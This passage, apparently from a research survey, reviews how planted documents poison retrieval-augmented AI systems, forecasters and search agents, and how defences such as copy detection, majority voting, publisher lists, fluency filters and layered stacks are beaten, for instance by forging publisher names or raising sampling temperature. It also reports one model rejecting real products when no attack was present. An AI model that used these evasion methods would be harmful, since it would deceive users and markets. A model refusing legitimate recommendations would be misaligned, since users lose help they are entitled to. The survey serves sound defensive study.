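| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewritten by phi4 with invented details | 74% |
| Ordinary journalistic reuse of the same source | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

A flag is strong evidence of copying, because plain phi4 rewrites are flagged about 90 times as often as independent reports. However, the 1% in the last row comes from a single error in 100 pairs, and the true rate could be as high as 5%.

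Passing the test is much weaker evidence of independence. Journalists who build an article on a press release or agency story usually add names and figures of their own, so 83% of these articles passed, compared with 99% of independent ones. A pass therefore lowers the odds of ordinary reuse by only about a sixth.

Comparing the texts' meanings worked less well than comparing names, because independent reports of the same event mean nearly the same thing. At a threshold that flagged 5% of a comparison set, the best embedding model detected 75% of the phi4 rewrites, while the novelty test detected 91%.

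The novelty test can also mistake a contradiction for a copy. Metales and colleagues acknowledge that "The minister confirmed the payment" and "the minister denied the payment" contain the same names. An article that debunks a false story may repeat most of the story's names and figures. If the system then shows the judge only the earliest report in the chain, the judge would see the false story but not the correction.

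### A test with real articles

Metales and colleagues next inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and rewrites of them, and ran both detectors on the text. The judges saw only the outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim. The table shows the share of claims each judge accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
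|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in verbatim or lightly edited copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

These results are much better than the simulation's, partly because a copy can match any earlier copy in the chain, not only the original. The detector's misses also came in clusters. In a separate check, phi4 rewrote each of 20 original articles ten times, and the novelty test caught all ten rewrites for 85% of the articles. If the misses had been independent, that figure would have been only about 54%. Some articles were apparently hard to recognise in any version.

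The first row is too favourable because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those copies. The rows for rewrites don't have this problem, but they rely on the same 20 articles and one rewriting model. An attacker who chose the hardest articles might do much better.

The drop in accepted true claims also depended on the judge. It was larger for Llama 3.2 (10 percentage points) than for phi4 (about 2) because repetition had been leading Llama 3.2 to accept true claims as well as false ones.

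### Shared mistakes

Another way to detect copying is to look for shared mistakes. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that two sources with the same false information are much more likely to be connected than two with the same true information.

Suppose two websites each get 10% of facts wrong, and every fact has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites work separately, they give the same wrong answer 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the time. If one copies the other, they share a wrong answer 10% of the time. Copying therefore makes a shared mistake 100 times as likely, but a shared correct answer only about 1.1 times as likely (90% compared with 81%).

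Looking for shared mistakes could catch some of the journalistic reuse that the novelty test misses, but somebody has to know which answers are wrong, so the method is useless in a data void. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that it also fails when a site copies from an accurate source, because there are few mistakes to share.

### Collusion

Collusion is an agreement among publishers to make the same false claim without copying one another's text. Two outlets might agree to report that a company's factory has poisoned a river. One writes about an invented angler who found dead fish and the other about an invented laboratory test, so the articles share little besides the company's name.

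No detector in the study could handle colluding outlets. With real articles, the rule that required two chains accepted 99% of the colluding lies. Showing the judge one report per chain changed nothing, because each outlet's report was already its own chain. The detectors wrongly merged only 1% of the colluding pairs, about the same share as for honest independent reports.

An agreement made before the writing began connects the outlets, and it need not leave any trace in the articles. Honest reporters covering a real spill could have produced the same two texts, so Bara's proof applies most directly to this case.

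Merging reports more readily would catch some colluders but would also treat more honest reporters as copies. When Metales and colleagues raised the rate of wrong merges in the simulation from 5% to 30%, the share of colluding lies that phi4 accepted fell from 58% to 48%, and the share of true claims it accepted fell from 49% to 42%.

Evidence from outside the articles, such as common ownership or suspicious timing, may still expose a connection between the outlets. Outlets that collude repeatedly may also build up a record of shared falsehoods if somebody later proves the claims false, but a pair that colludes only once leaves no such record.

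Bara notes that any system that gives more weight to independent sources also gives publishers a reason to hide their connections. Cryptography might eventually let two publishers prove that their declared sources are different without naming them, which would help journalists with confidential sources. But the proof would cover only the sources the publishers chose to declare, and colluding publishers could declare two invented ones.

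## Majority votes and layered defences

A system can limit the damage from planted text without working out which documents are planted. One way is to give each document a single vote, which works only while genuine documents outnumber planted ones. Another is to stack several imperfect defences, so that one may catch text that another misses. This works only if the defences fail on different texts.

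### One document, one answer

An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single persuasive passage can override the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed RobustRAG, which asks the language model the same question once per passage, showing it only that passage each time, and then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore spoil only one of the answers being combined.

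For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Vienna" and "The capital was Vienna" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, discards the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest. It counts each keyword only once per answer, so a passage that repeats a false name fifty times adds only one to that name's count.

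Suppose a system retrieves seven passages to find out when a bridge opened, and one is planted. Of the six honest passages, four say 1932, one wrongly says 1923 and one gives no date. The planted passage can raise 1923 to two votes at most, so 1932 wins by four to two. If four of the seven are planted, the attacker wins by four to three even if all three honest passages say 1932.

In general, the right answer is safe if

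votes for the right answer − votes for the runner-up > number of planted passages,

counting only the votes of honest passages on the left. The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. No detector in the earlier sections offers anything comparable.

Xiang and colleagues tested this protection with one planted passage out of ten. Two small models were guaranteed to answer 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news correctly, but only 26% to 38% of questions with free-text answers. These are worst-case figures, and the attacks the team ran did much less damage. With the keyword method, Mistral-7B was guaranteed to answer 38% of the free-text news questions correctly, but it answered 72% correctly under a PoisonedRAG attack, compared with 16% without the defence. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with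 the defence.

The guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten passages are planted, and it can fail with fewer. Only passages that answer the question count toward the vote, so if just three genuine passages mention the date, three planted ones are enough for a tie.

Reading passages separately should also stop the InceptionRAG attack, which splits a false claim between two documents. But it makes it harder to answer legitimate questions that draw on two documents, a problem Xiang and colleagues left for future work.

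### Five hundred forecasts

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested separate answering and two other defences against the same attack. They attacked AI forecasting systems, which search the news and estimate the probability of an event. Someone who wants to move that estimate, perhaps to make money on a prediction market, only has to publish articles that the system will find.

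The test used 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, mostly from the prediction market Polymarket, and 17.4 million news articles from Common Crawl. For each question, the forecaster could search only articles crawled in the 60 days before the forecast date. It retrieved 20 articles, had a language model rate their relevance from 1 to 6, kept the highest-rated ones, and took the median of five forecasts.

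Lu and Zhang compared three forecasters. The first used Qwen2.5-7B, and the second used the same model with a stricter relevance filter and a more cautious prompt. The third used Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama. Qwen also wrote the planted articles, which looked like ordinary news reports. The researchers added these articles to their own copy of the collection and did not publish them.

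Forecasts vary even without an attack. When Lu and Zhang ran the first forecaster twice, 12% of its forecasts crossed the 50% line by chance. Adding articles on a subject can also move a forecast, whatever the articles say, so the researchers added five neutral articles per question as a control. Of the forecasts that had been below 50%, 30% rose above it. When the five articles argued for "yes", 74% did. The slant of the articles thus accounts for about 44 percentage points. Without the control, the researchers would have attributed all 74 to the attack.

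A single slanted article flipped 56% of these forecasts, and ten flipped 89%. The first forecaster initially put the chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 at 15%, but raised it to 95% after five invented reports. The articles also worked on Hermes 3, although a different model had written them.

### Three defences against the same articles

Lu and Zhang tested the defences on the first forecaster. The table gives the share of forecasts that moved from below 50% to above it, without subtracting the effect of neutral articles.

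| Defence | Planted articles per question | Forecasts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | One | 56% |
| None | Five | 74% |
| Publisher list | Five, from unknown publishers | 14% |
| Publisher list | Five, with forged publisher names | 77% |
| Separate answering | One | 18% |
| Separate answering | Five | 52% |
| Fluency filter | Five, with normal generation settings | Filter removed every article |
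| Fluency filter | Five, with a higher temperature | 67% |

The publisher list admitted only the 2,000 outlets with the most articles in the collection. It reduced the attack to chance level until the researchers relabelled the same articles with names from the list. The publisher's name was only a label in the data, and the list did not verify it. The forecaster's estimates also moved equally far whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure site. A list that relied on signed records or verified domains would be much harder to bypass.

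For separate answering, the system made one forecast from each article and one with no articles, then took the median. This worked well against one planted article, since the 18% is only slightly above the 12% to 13% that the defence produced by chance. With five planted articles, the system had about seven forecasts, so the planted articles determined the median. But nearly half of the forecasts stayed below 50%, perhaps because each planted article had to persuade the model without apparent support from the other four. Separate answering also made the forecasts more accurate when there was no attack, which is rare for a defence.

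The fluency filter mentioned earlier discarded the most predictable articles, including 5% of the real ones. It caught every planted article until the attacker raised the temperature, and 31% afterwards. Planted articles initially had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for real news. The higher temperature raised the planted articles' median to 5.8 without making them less persuasive.

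Lu and Zhang didn't test the three defences together, but an attacker could easily combine the countermeasures. Forged names would get five planted articles past the list. If the fluency filter then removed 31% of them, about 3.4 would remain among some 5.4 forecasts, which is still a majority.

### Why a stricter filter made the attack stronger

Without an attack, the second forecaster was the most accurate of the three, but planted articles affected it more than they affected the first. After subtracting the effect of neutral articles, five slanted articles raised its estimates by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 for the first forecaster.

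Lu and Zhang blame the relevance filter. Planted articles had an average relevance rating of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for real ones, because the planted articles were written with the question in mind and the real ones were written to cover the news. A stricter filter therefore removed mostly real articles. The second forecaster kept at most five articles, and on average 3.7 of them were planted.

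The paper compares this with 4.1 out of ten for the first forecaster, which would mean the planted share rose from 41% to 74%. But ten was the most the first forecaster could keep. The paper's account of separate answering implies that it usually kept about six, which would put its planted share nearer 68%. The second forecaster also had a different prompt and lower starting estimates, which had more room to rise. The filter probably did some harm, but the experiment can't show how much.

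### How far the forecasting results apply

All three forecasters used small models from 2024 and forecast poorly even before anyone attacked them. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The first forecaster scored 0.250 without an attack, the same as answering 50% to every question. Only 15% of the questions turned out "yes", so answering 15% every time would have scored about 0.127, better than any of the forecasters.

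The first forecaster scored 0.159 without a news search and did worse with one, because it treated almost any coverage of an event as a sign that the event would happen. A model so easily swayed by real news will also be easy to sway with invented news. Larger models may be harder to sway, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the defences failed because the label could be forged and the majority was lost, and neither reason depends on the size of the model.

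### Different sources and repeated ones

Newer and larger models vary widely in how susceptible they are to planted pages. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as search agents, which run their own web searches and then write an answer. The 44 questions asked for recommendations on health, finance, legal problems and consumer technology. For each search, the team took ten real Google results and replaced one to three of them with pages promoting an invented brand. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended that brand.

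Across all attack types, the success rate ranged from 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. Instructions hidden in a page's code worked 0.3% of the time on average. A single page that looked like an institutional study worked 14% of the time. Three pages that agreed without mentioning one another worked 25% of the time, and three that cited one another worked 37% of the time.

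The team varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash to find out what made agreement persuasive. When the pages appeared to be different kinds of source, such as a review, a forum thread and a news story, success rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Showing more copies of the same institutional page made almost no difference. Placing the planted pages at the top or the bottom of the results made no significant difference either.

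Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, had reacted similarly to copied news reports. It wasn't swayed by repeats from one outlet, but it was by the same text from three. Ignoring repeats is sensible, but an attacker can get around it by publishing under three names. If the three pages also share no text, copy detectors can't find the collusion. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the number of sources only on Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable of their models, so others may respond less strongly.

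### Telling an agent to cross-check

Chen and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of telling the agent to be careful. They gave three models a prompt that ranked types of evidence, required two or three independent sources for any claim and warned that web pages might be hostile. The table shows attack success before and after the prompt was added.

| Planted pages | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.7 |
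|---|---|---|---|
| One that looks institutional | 27% → 25% | 23% → 18% | 25% → 5% |
| Three that agree | 73% → 55% | 34% → 14% | 30% → 7% |
| Three that cite one another | 66% → 68% | 61% → 45% | 45% → 25% |

The prompt helped most of the time, and it helped MiniMax M2.7 a good deal. It did not help Gemini 3 Flash against pages that cited one another, where the two-point rise is a single question out of 44. An agent can follow the prompt's cross-checking rule literally and still fail, because the rule requires two or three independent sources and the attacker has supplied three that look independent. The prompt also contained other advice, so the rule may not account for all of the improvement.

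Models that resisted the attacks did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated, then answered from the other results. GPT-5.4-mini, which the attacks fooled only 0.8% of the time, seldom searched more than once and seemed to rely on what it had learned in training.

In one test, researchers asked about skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and planted three pages recommending an invented one. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases, and the newer GPT-5.5 in 16. Prior knowledge is little help in judging a product that doesn't exist. Claude never recommended the invented skill, but it also rejected real products. In ten questions about OpenClaw, a real open-source assistant, it rejected the assistant or its skills eight times when there was no attack.

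### When another layer helps

Layered defences usually block a text if any one layer flags it. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of planted texts and wrongly blocks 1% of honest ones. If their errors are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of planted texts get through, and about 3% of honest texts are blocked. But if 5% of planted texts have some property that defeats all three layers, at least 5% get through, fifty times as many. An attacker who discovers that property can get every planted text through by giving it that property.

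Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem for images and video in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*. Two detectors trained on the same data may have learned the same shortcut, and a watermark and a signed record from one company may depend on the same key registry. They recommend grouping signals that share a training source, an issuer or a vulnerability, and not counting several signals from one group as separate pieces of evidence.

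Many defences for text can fail together, so they count as fewer separate layers than they seem to. Perplexity, log-rank and Binoculars all use a language model's word probabilities, so a change in how the attacker generates text can affect all three. Majority votes and checks for agreement among documents both depend on how many of the documents are planted. A record of who uploaded a document doesn't depend on its wording or on the number of planted documents, so adding it to a fluency filter or a vote should help more than adding another test of the same kind.

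### Three layers with one weakness

*TriShieldRAG* is the most detailed test of such a stack. Its first layer checks each document for signs of planting, such as repetitive wording or a verbatim copy of the user's question. The second ranks the remaining documents by a trust score made up of the source's reputation (45%), agreement with the other documents (35%) and relevance (20%). In the third layer, models from three companies read the documents and vote. If no two agree, the system drops the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and takes a second vote.

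The researchers tested the three layers on 100 questions from Natural Questions, using a store of 2.7 million passages and PoisonedRAG's five planted documents per question. The layers cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. Almost all of the reduction came from one rule in the first layer. PoisonedRAG's documents repeat the question word for word, which gave each one a suspicion score of exactly 0.5, the lowest score that the layer blocks.

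The researchers then removed the repeated question and gave the documents ordinary titles. All 500 documents passed the first layer, and the other two provided no protection:

| Questions | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, three layers | Changed attack, no defence | Changed attack, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79% | 1% | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 89% | 10% | 86% | 85% |

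The paper describes the change as having no downside for the attacker, but its figures show that the attack's success rate without any defence fell from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions. The first layer therefore had some value even after the attacker had beaten it. On HotpotQA the drop was only three points.

On Natural Questions, the defence made matters worse because its second and third layers relied on the same evidence. Planted documents that make the same claim use similar words, so they agree with one another more than honest documents do. The researchers had expected the agreement score to favour planted documents only when they made up more than half of those retrieved, but it did so from 21% on Natural Questions and 25% on HotpotQA, though only from 56% on MS MARCO. Above these shares, an honest document could easily be the least trusted of the five. When the three models disagreed,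 the third layer discarded the least trusted document and held the second vote on the rest.

Using models from three companies didn't make the votes independent, because all three read the same documents. When all five documents were planted, the models agreed almost completely (0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the attacker's answer won 99% of the time. Agreement was nearly as high (0.94) with no planted documents, so it didn't show whether the models were right. RobustRAG instead makes the votes independent by having one model read each document separately.

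The system also made mistakes when there was no planted text. The three models sometimes worded the same fact differently enough to count as a disagreement, and the system discarded a legitimate document for 11 of the 100 questions. The test made the defence's task easier by labelling the planted documents as coming from an untrusted source, which a real system would have to work out for itself.

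### Defences with opposite weaknesses

*GuardRAG* (2026) describes a filter that retrieves extra documents, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and discards suspicious groups. When the search returns only a few planted documents, the pattern becomes too faint for the filter to detect. Voting works well against a few planted documents but struggles against many, so the two defences might complement each other. However, the filter can also discard legitimate documents that agree closely, which would remove some of the most useful documents from the vote.

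An attacker might find a number of planted documents that defeats both the majority vote and GuardRAG. In Pathak and Sharma's experiments, the most successful groups that passed every filter took an average of 4.5 or 8.8 of the ten places, depending on the embedding model. A vote might still produce the right answer at 4.5 if nearly all the honest documents gave it, but not at 8.8. Their filters worked differently from GuardRAG's, so these results only roughly indicate how GuardRAG and a vote would perform together.

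Combining vector search, which matches meaning, with keyword search, which matches words, is another example. A document designed to rank highly in one may not do so in the other. *RAGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to the 2025 system of the same name, presents a defence with one layer at retrieval and another when the model answers. Its test documents targeted vector search. With keyword search alone and no defence, they almost never succeeded, even when they made up 30% of the collection.

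*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also tests an attacker who adapts to the defence. Adding a second kind of search to vector search cut the success of an attack designed for vector search alone from 38% to 0% in 50 attempts. An attacker who did the extra work of designing documents for both kinds of search succeeded 20% to 44% of the time, depending on the settings. At the settings the paper recommends, the success rate was 36% to 44%, about the same as the original attack's 38% against vector search alone.

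### Attackers who adapt to every layer

That experiment comes closest to testing a combined defence against an attacker who adapts to all of it, but it covers only two ways of searching. None of these 2026 studies runs a convincing test, which would combine defences based on different evidence, such as upload records, separate answering and the demand-based detection described earlier, and let the attacker work against all of them at once.

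*ShieldRAG* (2026) mixes several attack methods in one set of documents, which is harder to defend against than a single method. With five planted documents per question, its defence held each of three methods to 0–2% success on Natural Questions. Against a mixture, success rose to 5% and the share of correct answers fell from at least 85% to 77%. The defence still did well, but the attackers had not adapted their documents to beat it.

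Yingyan He designed an attack for each of the three layers protecting the building regulations, and none beat the ordinary attack. This is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems. The version aimed at the network of facts could produce planted text for only 32 of the 72 questions. The version aimed at the check of the finished answer did slightly worse than the ordinary attack even with no defence, apparently because putting a false claim next to its own supporting sentence made it less likely to replace the correct figure. A second round used only that check, so this was the only version tested against the layer it was meant to evade. It did not succeed on any question where the ordinary attack had failed.

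Studies of layered defences also need to count the errors that the layers cause. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without a defence. Some defences prevented attacks on certain questions but led the system to give the attacker's answer on others, where it had not done so undefended. A single success rate combines the two effects and hides the second. Changing the definition of a successful attack, for example by no longer counting answers that mention the false claim without endorsing it, could also change which defence performed best.
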